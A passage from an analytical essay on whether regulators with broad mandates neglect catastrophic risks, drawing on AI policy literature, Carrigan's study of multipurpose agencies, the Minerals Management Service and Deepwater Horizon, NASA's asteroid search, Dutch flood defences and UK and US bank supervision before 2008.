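Even when all three conditions are met, a catastrophe can still happen if nobody acts. According to a report in Air Freight News, investigators counted more than 15,000 incidents since 2021 in which helicopters and airliners came close to each other near Reagan airport in Washington. In January 2025 a military helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. The near misses were frequent and recorded, and they closely resembled the collision. Legislators from both parties have asked why the FAA did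 nothing about them for years.

### Common ground in AI policy

In AI policy, the same view holds that work on present harms and work on future ones support each other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that researchers were wrong to treat privacy and algorithmic bias as disconnected from the risks of AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They wrote that people worried about the long term should care about current policy because today's rules and collaborations could shape later outcomes. People working on current problems could use the forecasting and planning done by those focused on the long term.

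Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for the two groups to cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure but not on the reasons for it. For example, someone worried about online fraud and someone worried about uncontrollable AI might both want researchers to think about misuse before they publish a powerful model. Stix and Maas also saw room for agreement on military AI, disinformation, and technology that governments or companies could use to steer people's behaviour.

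They supported the proposal with historical examples. A public quarrel in 2003 over what nanotechnology could do split that field and, they suggest, reduced its political influence. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who agreed about the dangers of missile defence helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These examples concern experts' influence on policy, and none involves a regulator whose routine work later proved useful in a catastrophe. They are therefore better evidence for cooperation among advocates than for giving one agency both jobs.

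Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement may break down without warning when changes in AI make the hidden disagreement matter. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that doesn't commit them to anything.

Agreeing on particular measures is easier than agreeing on priorities. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on current harms, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need governing. The group could therefore support stricter oversight of those models for its own reasons and still oppose an agency devoted to superintelligence.

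Some of the capacity built for today's harms would be useful against larger ones. A regulator that audits hiring software needs technical staff, the power to demand information from developers and a channel for complaints, and it could use all three in a more serious case. Whether it would also learn about catastrophes depends on how similar the causes are. Stix and Maas mention a dispute among experts over whether the failures of present systems are small-scale versions of the problems far more advanced AI would pose. If they are, regulators could study them much as CAST studied runway incidents. But if a hiring program discriminates because of skewed historical data, and a future system causes a disaster by pursuing a goal its developers never intended, regulators may learn very little about the second problem from thousands of reports about the first.

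## The view that agency design and politics matter more than breadth

Supporters of the first two views disagree about whether breadth hurts or helps. On a third view, two agencies with equally broad mandates can perform very differently, depending on how each divides its work and what politicians want from it. The policy scholar Christopher Carrigan makes the fullest case for this view.

### Scoring 144 agencies

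Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Half of each programme's grade was a results score, from 0 to 100, for how far it had met its goals. Carrigan averaged the results scores of 1,062 programmes, weighted by funding, to get one score for each of the 144 agencies that ran them. He counted an agency as a multipurpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as research or grants.

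| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose regulators | 38 | 47.9 |
| Agencies that only regulate | 11 | 63.3 |
| Agencies that do not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |

Multipurpose regulators scored 24% lower than pure regulators and 15% lower than agencies that do not regulate. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's book gives the gaps as 32% and 17%, but those figures are how much higher the other two groups scored. The comparison with pure regulators depends on only 11 agencies, so Carrigan's main tests combine pure regulators with the agencies that do not regulate.

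Agencies differ in other ways that might explain the gap, so Carrigan estimated an equation of this form:

score = *a* + *b* × (1 if multipurpose regulator, otherwise 0) + *c* × political leaning + *d* × log(funding) + error

The estimate of *b* was −9.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. It was also −9.5 when he dropped political leaning and compared agencies only with others in the same cabinet department. That is about a fifth of the average multipurpose regulator's score.

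Multipurpose regulators scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their other programmes (48.2). If one mission were crowding out another, they should have done well on the favoured mission and badly on the neglected one. Combining different kinds of programme also doesn't seem to be harmful in general. For each of six other kinds of programme, Carrigan ran the same test on agencies that combined it with something else. The effect was clearly negative for only one kind, services that federal employees deliver directly.

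Confusion about goals explains part of the gap. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at multipurpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. When Carrigan adjusted for this, the gap shrank but remained substantial. He suspects that these agencies' jobs are harder to coordinate, in which case splitting up the agencies would not remove the difficulty.

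The scores may be biased because the executive branch was rating itself. Agencies that experts considered more conservative did better under President George W. Bush's budget office. Moving from an agency about as liberal as the Department of Labor to one about as conservative as the Department of the Interior added 11 points, more than the penalty for being a multipurpose regulator. Carrigan's equation adjusts for this. He also argues that random mistakes by examiners would only make the result less precise, and that examiners had little reason to penalise mixed agencies because they rated programmes one at a time. Still, the equation accounts for only 11% of the variation in scores, and legislators may give an agency several duties because its field is already difficult.

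A bigger problem for tail risks is that the scores measure whether programmes met their goals. *Detailed Information on the Minerals Management Service*, the White House's 2005 assessment of the MMS's offshore safety programme, rated it "Effective" and gave it 78% for results. Part of the evidence was that no platform had spilled more than 1,000 barrels since 1982, but the Deepwater Horizon spill happened five years after the assessment.

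The programme's goals covered deaths, serious injuries, inspections and barrels spilled per million produced. When officials set the target for deaths, they left out the worst recent year so that one accident with many victims would not make the target too easy. That is a sensible way to push for fewer ordinary accidents, but it does not measure whether a catastrophe has become less likely. Carrigan's finding is therefore decent evidence that multipurpose regulators are worse at meeting their goals, but weak evidence about disasters.

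### The Minerals Management Service from 1982 to 2010

Before the MMS took over in 1982, two agencies divided some of its duties. The Bureau of Land Management prepared and sold offshore leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected royalties on the oil. The Survey was a scientific body and was not good at collecting them. An independent commission found that it was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil without reporting it.

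In January 1982, Interior Secretary James Watt moved royalty collection to the new MMS, and later that year he added offshore leasing and safety. The House Appropriations Committee approved, because the old division had "often caused problems of neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

Critics trace the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill to the merger of leasing, royalty collection and safety oversight in one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Royalties depend on production, so an agency that collects them has a reason not to slow drilling. Congress also let the MMS cover part of its budget from rent that oil companies paid on their leases. One division handled both leasing and safety, so the same managers had to promote drilling and restrain it. Government investigators found that staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sporting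 events from the companies they oversaw. A separate safety agency would at least have no leasing targets to meet.

Carrigan finds the argument about royalties unconvincing because the MMS kept royalty collection well away from offshore safety. Royalty collection was based near Denver, while most offshore staff worked near the Gulf of Mexico. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana. The two sides also cooperated poorly. When companies corrected their production figures, offshore staff did not pass the corrections on to the people checking royalties, which would be surprising if the offshore office had been preoccupied with revenue.

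The rent gave inspectors little reason to be lenient either. Companies paid it only on leases that were not yet producing, and Congress decided in advance how much the MMS could keep. As for the gifts, one employee told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns. A separate safety agency would probably have recruited many of the same people.

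The budgets are better evidence for the crowding-out view than the inspectors' supposed motives. From 1986 to 2009, congressional auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about the MMS's royalty work and only seven mainly about its offshore work. Congress responded to the complaints about royalties by providing money. Between 1983 and 1997, royalty staff rose from 466 to 691, while offshore staff fell from almost 1,100 to 853 and the budget for offshore regulation fell by 24% after inflation. That budget rose by 28% over the next twelve years, but total staff did not grow.

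Carrigan takes this as a sign that the two divisions competed for resources rather than working together to maximise revenue. It also fits Biber's theory, since missing royalty payments are easy to count and the Native American landowners who were owed them complained. But the crowding out happened in Congress, and a separate safety agency would also have depended on Congress for its budget.

The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious. Carrigan accepts that combining them made it easier for the MMS to favour drilling, but attributes the pressure to do so largely to presidents, Congress and public opinion. The Cato Institute's review describes how Congress nearly abolished the agency in the mid-1990s, then passed a law in 1995 to encourage deepwater drilling. After that, the MMS could help secure its future by leasing more and raising more revenue. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog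 post on the spill, argues that when the agency sped up permits, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. An agency responsible only for safety would not have sold leases, but it would still have faced pressure from the same legislators.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the break-up on 19 May 2010, a month after the explosion. Royalty collection moved out almost intact that October. Separating leasing from safety took another year because the two relied on much of the same work. A single environmental study, for example, might inform both the decision to lease an area and the rules for drilling there. The department acknowledged in its plan that the new bureaus would still have to coordinate closely.

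Carrigan doesn't deny that conflicting goals may have contributed to the spill. But he argues that separation has drawbacks, so reformers should be reasonably confident that the conflict made the regulator lax, that this laxity mattered to the disaster, and that separation would correct it. The MMS might have reduced the conflict without creating a new agency by selling leases and inspecting rigs from separate buildings, though with some loss of coordination.

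### An asteroid search inside a space agency

An asteroid at least 140 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region, hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years. NASA is responsible for finding these asteroids, as well as for exploring planets and keeping astronauts alive. It has made more than a minimal effort to find them, which suggests that broad mandates don't always crowd out tail risks.

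NASA has found nearly all the largest near-Earth objects. In 1994, a House committee asked it to catalogue within ten years the asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA opened an office for the work in 1998 and adopted a goal of finding 90% of them within a decade. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) put the share found at about 95%. For much of that time, the programme had only $4 million a year.

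The next target was much harder: a 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The budget stayed at $4 million until 2009. By 2014 the budget had reached $40 million, but the auditors found a single executive managing a loose collection of projects without milestones or a cost estimate. That executive had overseen 64 grants, contracts and other awards in 2013. NASA then thought it had found only 10% of the objects, a figure the auditors have since revised to 24%.

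NASA responded in 2016 by creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, in the first test of asteroid deflection. It also wrote procedures for warning the rest of the government, and used them in January 2025 when the estimated chance of a newly found asteroid hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%. Further observations soon ruled out the impact.

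The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) estimated that by April 2025 NASA had found 45% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. Congress had asked for 90% by 2020. NASA's planetary defense office still had only one full-time civil servant, assisted by a contractor and several part-time staff.

Here the answer to the third test is close to "yes". Planetary defence competes for money with missions that explore the solar system, and the auditors cite evidence that many scientists considered it less valuable. They concluded that NASA had not made it a priority over the previous decade. Finding the remaining objects requires a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor. NASA expected the project to need $174.2 million in fiscal year 2023, but the project received $90 million. Funding shortages delayed the planned launch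 from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Six in ten Americans call asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA, so a lack of public interest doesn't explain the low funding.

A separate asteroid agency would have avoided that competition, but it would have lost much of the capacity that NASA's asteroid work shares with its other missions. NASA built one space telescope to study faint stars and galaxies, then reactivated it in 2013 to look for asteroids. NASA used it to discover 215 near-Earth objects and measure more than 3,000. Radio dishes that communicate with distant spacecraft also serve as asteroid radar. A small agency could have borrowed this equipment, though presumably after NASA's own missions had finished with it.

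NASA was still building its NEO Surveyor telescope in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). According to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), astronomers know of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, but discoveries in 2026 are a few hundred behind those in 2025. NEO Surveyor will need 10 to 12 years to complete the survey, so NASA will probably reach its 2020 target around 2040. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* reports that NASA has planned no discovery mission after NEO Surveyor and projects a large drop in planetary defence funding after the 2027 fiscal year.

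### Dutch flood defences

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers at Rijkswaterstaat, the national public works agency, had known since before the Second World War that many of the dikes were too low, but the war and then reconstruction took priority.

Within weeks, the government appointed a commission to decide how safe the country should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig treated the height of a dike as an economic problem. In a simplified version, each extra metre costs *k*, a flood would do damage *V*, and the yearly chance of a flood falls with the added height *h* as *p* = *p*₀e^(−*ah*). With a discount rate *r*, the total cost is

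*kh* + *pV*/*r*

where the second term is the present value of all future flood losses. The total is lowest when one more metre would cost exactly as much as the losses it prevents, which gives a best yearly flood chance of

*p** = *rk*/(*aV*)

Suppose the discount rate is 3%, *a* is 3 (so that each metre cuts the chance of a flood about twentyfold), each metre costs €1 billion and a flood would do €100 billion of damage. The optimal chance of a flood is then 1 in 10,000. If the damage were only €10 billion, it would be 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a rational standard varies from place to place.

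The commission recommended that the sea defences of central Holland withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Parliament wrote that standard into law in 1996, with weaker standards for less exposed or less populated areas, down to 1 in 1,250 along the main rivers.

The law changed again in 2017. The old standard set the water level a dike had to withstand, but a dike can also fail because water seeps underneath it. The new standard limits the yearly chance of a flood from any kind of failure. For nearly all stretches, that limit ranges from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000. The aim is that by 2050 nobody living behind the main defences will have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Places where a flood would kill many people or do exceptional damage get more protection.

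The Netherlands did this without an agency devoted only to floods. Rijkswaterstaat looks after the large storm barriers, but it also runs motorways and shipping channels. Regional water boards maintain most of the dikes and also treat sewage, but they levy their own taxes, and residents elect most of their members. Under a law that took effect in 2012, a Delta Commissioner proposes a national programme of work each year, and a separate Delta Fund pays for the national share.

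The evidence that the system works comes from measurements of the dikes as well as from the decades without a comparable flood. Engineers can measure a dike's height and strength before a flood, and the law requires regular assessments.

### Targets, owners and money

Both programmes partly answer Biber's argument, because they gave officials a way to measure progress on a neglected goal between disasters. Anyone can check whether a dike meets the standard, or what share of large asteroids has been catalogued. Both programmes also came to have someone named as responsible for the work and money set aside for it, although NASA can still give planetary defence less than it needs.

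NASA got its target, funding and coordinating office at different times, which gives some idea of what each one does. The 2005 target came with no immediate budget increase, and the search sped up after the money arrived. The 2016 office improved coordination without many staff of its own. The target was useful even when NASA missed it, because people could see how far NASA had fallen short. In 2022, Congress told NASA to give priority to the new telescope and to report every year until it meets the 90% target.

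Two cases are too few to show that this combination usually works. The MMS also had numerical targets, a division responsible for offshore safety and, eventually, some money from rents. But its targets counted ordinary injuries and spills, while the targets for dikes and asteroids measure protection against the catastrophe itself. The Dutch and NASA also had an easier political problem. Dikes and telescopes cost money, but finding an asteroid doesn't reduce any industry's profits, whereas stricter rules for offshore drilling impose costs on companies with allies in Congress.

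## Did wider duties distract bank supervisors before 2008?

In October 2008 Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), one of Britain's largest banks, could no longer borrow enough, even overnight, to stay open. The Bank of England lent it emergency funds, and the government then invested £45.5 billion in exchange for shares that were worth about £20 billion by the end of 2011. The recession that followed the wider crisis cost the country far more.

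The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised RBS, was responsible for both prudential supervision (whether a financial firm can survive losses and withdrawals) and conduct supervision (how the firm treats its customers). The same FSA teams did both at the big banks, and the FSA also oversaw the conduct of some 25,000 financial intermediaries. The case is a good test of the crowding-out view because unfair sales are a typical routine harm and the failure of a giant bank is a tail risk.

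Most of the evidence comes from *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), an unusually detailed study by the Financial Services Authority (FSA) of its own failure. It should be read with some caution because the government had decided in June 2010 to break up the FSA and separate its two kinds of work, which gave the FSA's leaders reason to agree that combining them had been a problem. It was also more comfortable for them to blame duties assigned by Parliament than their own choices. The figures on agendas and staff are less open to this bias than the conclusions.

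### What the board discussed

The FSA's reviewers went through the minutes of its board from January 2006 to July 2007, the last 19 months before the crisis began.

| Business before the FSA board | Total | About banks' prudential risks |
|---|---|---|
| Major topics for discussion | 61 | 1 |
| Items in the chief executive's report | 110 | 1 |
| Items in the report of the director responsible for major banks | 229 | 5 |

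That makes 7 items out of 400, and the board's interest was smaller than even that count suggests. Three of the director's five items concerned European regulatory initiatives. The other two concerned rival bids by RBS and Barclays for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. RBS won, and the purchase contributed to its failure. The board discussed how to share responsibilities with the Dutch regulator but not whether either bidder could bear the risk.

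The board spent much of its time on conduct. It dealt with the aftermath of trouble at the insurer Equitable Life, a review of how firms sold financial products to the public, and a programme called Treating Customers Fairly. The minutes recorded only subjects and conclusions, and board members later told the reviewers that they had also discussed the banks' soundness informally and had thought the risks manageable.

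The board's risk committee fits the crowding-out view less well. In November 2005 it considered six issues in detail. Four concerned small firms or consumers, but the other two were the effect of natural disasters on insurers and the resilience of markets to shocks such as terrorist attacks or avian flu. So the committee made time for rare catastrophes, though not for a banking crisis. In April 2007 it discussed American sub-prime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Members wondered whether markets might suddenly change, but also noted that the US authorities expected no knock-on effect on other mortgages. Conduct work had not kept the subject off the agenda that day, but the committee underestimated the risk.

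### Six supervisors for a global bank

Six people supervised RBS in August 2007, compared with 23 in 2011. The bank operated in more than 50 countries and employed 226,400 people. From February 2007 its supervisors shared a manager with the Barclays team, and one person covered the investment banking divisions of both banks. That person left in September 2007, after the crisis had begun, and the FSA did not fill the post until the end of April 2008.

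Treating Customers Fairly took up much of this small team's time. The FSA launched it in late 2003 after a series of scandals in which firms had sold people unsuitable pensions, mortgages and bonds. Firms had to show, with internal documents and real examples, that they treated customers fairly at every stage from product design to after-sales service. Supervisors read the documents and visited the banks to check. According to the FSA, this work absorbed "a lot of Supervision Team resource and management attention" while prudential risks were growing fast. This is a judgement rather than a count of hours, but it is close to the evidence that the third test requires.

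The other great demand on the FSA's experts was prudential work on Basel II, a new international agreement on bank capital. Basel II allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate how risky each type of loan was. A bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred categories and models for the FSA to assess. In 2006 and 2007 this work occupied a very large share of the FSA's specialists in prudential risk. The reviewers concluded that it did not make any major bank significantly safer, because Basel II left total capital far too low. A regulator with only prudential duties would have had to do the same work.

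Something similar happened with liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes at short notice. The FSA recognised in 2003 that its liquidity rules had faults. In April 2004 it decided not to consult on new ones, partly because capital reform, another prudential task, had a higher priority. RBS went on to rely heavily on short-term borrowing, and a run on that borrowing was the immediate cause of its failure.

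The supervisors held 511 meetings with RBS between January 2005 and October 2008, so they did not lack contact with the bank. They called on specialists less often than the teams supervising similar banks did, and the reviewers found no sign that anyone had refused their requests for specialist help.

In 2005 the team supervising RBS identified its huge commercial property lending as a key risk and considered capping its commercial lending. The team decided against a cap because the FSA believed that growth and risk were matters for a bank's own directors. Instead it asked RBS to test how its loans would fare in a severe downturn. RBS was slow to do this properly, and the team did not reconsider the cap. Between 2007 and 2010 the bank lost £32.5 billion on its loans, with losses particularly concentrated in commercial property. The supervisors had known of the danger and had found time to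 discuss a cap, so the demands of their other duties do not explain why they rejected it.

By 2007 the FSA was supervising RBS less closely. Under a policy called the "regulatory dividend", firms that cooperated and seemed well run got lighter treatment, and the number of issues RBS had to address fell from 42 in 2005 to 16.

Staff shortages did matter when RBS bid for ABN AMRO. The same few people had to follow the bid while carrying out a full assessment of RBS, dealing with Barclays' rival bid and working on both Basel II and Treating Customers Fairly. The reviewers thought the FSA should have set up a dedicated team. The FSA's unclear authority also mattered, because RBS did not need its approval for the purchase. In 2012 Parliament's Treasury Committee rejected this as an excuse. Its *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* concluded that the FSA should have stepped in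 early and could still have done so at a late stage.

Supervisors mostly followed the FSA's procedures at RBS, but not at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on borrowing from financial markets. In September 2007, Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The FSA had held only eight formal supervisory meetings with it since the start of 2005, compared with 25 with RBS in 2005 alone. An internal audit, described in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision in Wake of Northern*, found too few staff and a failure to press the bank about its business model. The Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* mainly blamed the bank's directors, but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty. The FSA's board replied that adequate supervision might not have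 changed the outcome. The failure of RBS gives that some support, since its supervisors had largely done what their managers expected.

Bodies with other mandates also put off preparing for a bank failure. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* reports that in 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA together identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing institution. They did some work on the gaps but did not consider closing them a priority.

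### Why the banks seemed safe

The FSA's broad duties were only one reason its leaders chose to assign few people to the soundness of banks. Regulators, bankers and shareholders widely believed that financial innovation had made the system more stable by spreading risk, and they trusted the international capital rules. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, so a bank with £2 of capital for every £100 of assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than 2% of their value. Under the stricter definitions that regulators adopted after the crisis, RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The minimum is now 4.5%, and the largest banks are expected to hold at least 9.5% in normal times. Yet the reviewers found no evidence that RBS had broken the minimum then in force, so extra inspectors checking compliance with that rule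 would have passed the bank.

Politicians wanted less supervision. In May 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure him that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The same month the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation generally. The law also required the FSA to consider the competitiveness of British finance. The reviewers were almost certain that if the FSA had proposed higher capital or closer scrutiny of loans before the summer of 2007, it would have met fierce complaints. A separate prudential regulator would have answered to the same ministers.

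Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, connects these causes in his foreword to the report. Belief in stable markets made prudential risks seem less pressing than the treatment of customers, and the FSA's responsibility for both created a danger that it would shift its attention to conduct in quiet times. On this account, the complacency came from that belief rather than from the FSA's breadth, but breadth gave complacent officials other useful work to do. The board of a purely prudential regulator could hardly have spent 60 of its 61 major topics on something else, though it might still have been too confident in the Basel II rules.

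Once the crisis began, it drew the Financial Services Authority's (FSA's) attention away from other problems. Banks were reporting their borrowing costs each day for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and some of them understated these costs to look healthier. In phone calls in March and April 2008, Barclays gave the FSA fairly clear indications of this. Auditors later examined some 97,000 communications that mentioned LIBOR or a similar rate and found 74 that were relevant, 26 of which referred directly to the understating. In *FSA Internal Audit review of LIBOR Management Response* (2013), the FSA accepted that it had handled the information too narrowly, partly because it was busy with the crisis and partly because setting LIBOR was not a regulated activity.

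Biber's theory predicts that agencies will favour whatever is easiest to measure. The LIBOR episode suggests instead that an overstretched agency favours whatever seems most urgent, which was mis-selling before 2007 and the survival of the banks in 2008. If this is right, a broad regulator needs something to protect its work on a tail risk while that risk seems remote.

### A risk figure that leaves out the worst losses

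Supervisors did watch one measure of the risks that banks took in their trading. Value at risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. For a loss *L* over one day, the 99% value at risk is the smallest amount *v* for which

P(*L* > *v*) ≤ 1%

Suppose two portfolios each have a 99% value at risk of £10 million, meaning that each loses no more than £10 million on 99 days in 100. On the remaining day, the first loses £12 million and the second loses £1 billion. The second is far more dangerous, but both have the same value at risk because the measure shows only where the worst 1% of days begins, not how bad those days are. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, would be £12 million for the first portfolio and £1 billion for the second.

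Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate, because the data may not include the worst days. Suppose the second portfolio usually loses £12 million on a bad day but loses £1 billion, on average, once in 2,500 trading days, or about once a decade. Four years of records, or 1,000 trading days, would have a 67% chance (0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no £1 billion loss. A trader who collects a steady fee for bearing this risk will therefore probably look skilful over those four years.

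The Financial Services Authority criticised the capital rules for relying too much on value at risk. The rules led supervisors to focus on how well the models performed and pay too little attention to what the banks held. RBS had kept the highest-rated slices of bundled mortgage-related debt and at first assumed they would lose nothing. Its investment bank lost £2.5 billion on such structured credit in 2007 and 2008, excluding ABN AMRO's losses. Better measures of trading risk would not have been enough to save RBS, because its ordinary lending eventually lost nearly twice as much as all its credit trading.

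Biber's argument can apply even within a single mission, because checking one bank's model produces a file that a manager can review, while asking whether all banks' models are wrong may not. Moving conduct work to another agency would not change that.

### Warnings from inside the profession

Two economists at official institutions had explained why a calm period could be dangerous. In 2003 Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, argued for what he and others called a macroprudential approach, aimed at keeping the whole financial system stable, not only single firms. In a boom, rising prices make loans look safe, so banks lend more and prices rise further. Measured risk is therefore lowest while the real danger is growing. Firms can also harm each other by acting prudently. One bank that sells assets to protect itself does little damage, but if all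 banks sell together, prices collapse and every bank is weaker. Borio wanted banks to build up protection in good times to use in bad ones. His ideas circulated widely among central bankers, but few countries acted on them before the crisis.

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole that the way financial firms paid their managers encouraged them to take hidden tail risks, which earn a little extra in most years and lose an enormous amount in a few. Managers also had reason to copy each other, he argued, since a loss that everyone shares is easier to excuse. He warned that banks might stop trusting one another and that lending between them could freeze. The conference was honouring Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the audience was mostly unsympathetic. Lawrence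 Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, thought Rajan's premise was misguided and faintly Luddite.

Hindsight makes these warnings stand out from others that proved wrong. In the same years, many economists worried more that America's trade deficit would cause the dollar to collapse, which did not happen. Borio and Rajan described how a crisis could happen, but not when it would come or which banks would fail. Rajan also described the event that finally brought down RBS, when banks stopped lending to each other. The FSA's board thought this so improbable that it never explicitly discussed the possibility. On the first test, then, supervisors had good reason to know of the danger in general, though not that it was imminent.

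### Narrower regulators in the United States

Part of the danger lay outside bank supervision. Shadow banking consists of firms and markets that, like banks, borrow for short periods to fund longer investments, but without the same regulation or protection. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, found that this system had grown to rival traditional banking. Sometimes the answer to the second test is plainly "no". Insurance Journal (2011) reported that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the credit default swaps of the insurer American International Group (AIG), even though these contracts resembled insurance. Different priorities would not have given those regulators the authority to oversee the swaps.

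But the commission did not accept lack of power as a general excuse. It said the Securities and Exchange Commission could have required the big investment banks to hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup. It added that agencies that lacked authority could have asked for it.

AIG is also a good test of whether a narrower regulator would have done better. In 1999 it got approval to own a small savings bank, or thrift, in Delaware. ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up to the Job* explains that owning a thrift let a company have the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervise its whole group, which many firms wanted. The OTS did some consumer protection work, but its duties were much narrower than the FSA's, and its main concern was the safety of thrifts. AIG's thrift had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010 (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2010).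 AIG had been a trillion-dollar company, so the thrift was about a thousandth of the group.

The danger came from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had promised, for a fee, to cover other firms' losses on mortgage-related securities. As those securities lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, its customers could demand billions of dollars in cash as collateral. By September 2008 AIG could not pay, and the government rescued it.

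An OTS regional director told investigators that the agency's authority over parent companies was meant to protect the insured thrift, not to assess the risk an uninsured subsidiary posed to AIG. Yet the OTS had persuaded the European Union to accept it as supervisor of the entire group, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*. After a limited review of the swaps, the OTS judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a closer look. A week later, Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral. AIG had already sold the swaps by the time the OTS eventually criticised its oversight of Financial Products in a March 2008 letter, which is reported in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008).

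The OTS also failed with thrifts. It supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and IndyMac, which failed the same year. These may be fairer tests than AIG, because a thrift regulator was a strange choice to supervise a global insurer.

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight was narrower still. It supervised only two companies, the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and its only job was to keep them safe and sound. Both needed a government rescue in September 2008. They held very little capital, but Congress had written the low minimum requirements into law, and the companies had powerful allies in Congress. Having a single mission did not give the regulator the authority or political support to make them hold more.

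American mortgage lending also weakens the assumption that conduct and prudential work compete. *The Second S&L Scandal* (Hudson and Overton, 2009), a report from a consumer advocacy group, blames the failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac on high-risk lending that endangered both borrowers and depositors. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's prime example of regulatory failure was the Federal Reserve's refusal to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, which it could have done under a 1994 law to protect borrowers. A rule against lending people more than they could repay would have protected customers and reduced the losses that spread through the banks. This supports the view that routine regulation can help prevent catastrophes. Treating Customers Fairly did not work this way at RBS. The bank's fatal weaknesses were thin capital, short-term borrowing and bad commercial loans,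 and checking whether it treated retail customers fairly would have revealed little about them.

The commission's members disagreed about what caused the crisis. KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011) noted that the six Democratic appointees endorsed the report and the four Republican appointees dissented. One Republican, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the other three, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes, including a credit bubble, a housing bubble and a panic. They complained that the majority had listed everything that went wrong without separating causes from the failures that accompanied them. Neither the majority's main conclusions nor the dissenters' lists treat the breadth of regulators' mandates as a leading cause.

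In a newspaper article, Thomas, Hennessey and Holtz-Eakin added that simple explanations based on too little regulation leave out how global the crisis was. The same objection applies to blaming the FSA's structure, because banks failed under both broad and narrow regulators in different countries.

### Countries with separate regulators

Australia and Canada are the best examples for those who favour separating prudential supervision from conduct supervision. Australia had split the two between separate agencies in 1998, an arrangement known as "twin peaks". Canada had a prudential supervisor for its banks and another agency to oversee how they treated consumers. No large bank failed in either country during the financial crisis, and neither government had to put capital into one.

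The supervisors deserve some of the credit. Canada limited how many dollars of assets a bank could hold for each dollar of capital, regardless of the risk estimates from the bank's own models. Australia's prudential agency had demanded more capital against some of the riskier mortgages. In 2001, less than three years after the agency opened, the insurer HIH collapsed under its supervision, and a royal commission criticised the agency's slow response. The agency's narrow mandate had not prevented that failure, but it learned from the collapse and became noticeably tougher.

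Other advantages had little to do with the design of regulators. Australian banks made good profits at home, so they had less reason to buy American mortgage securities. Demand from China also supported Australia's economy. Canadian banks kept many of the mortgages they made, and the government insured a large share of them. Both governments also helped banks obtain funding during the panic.

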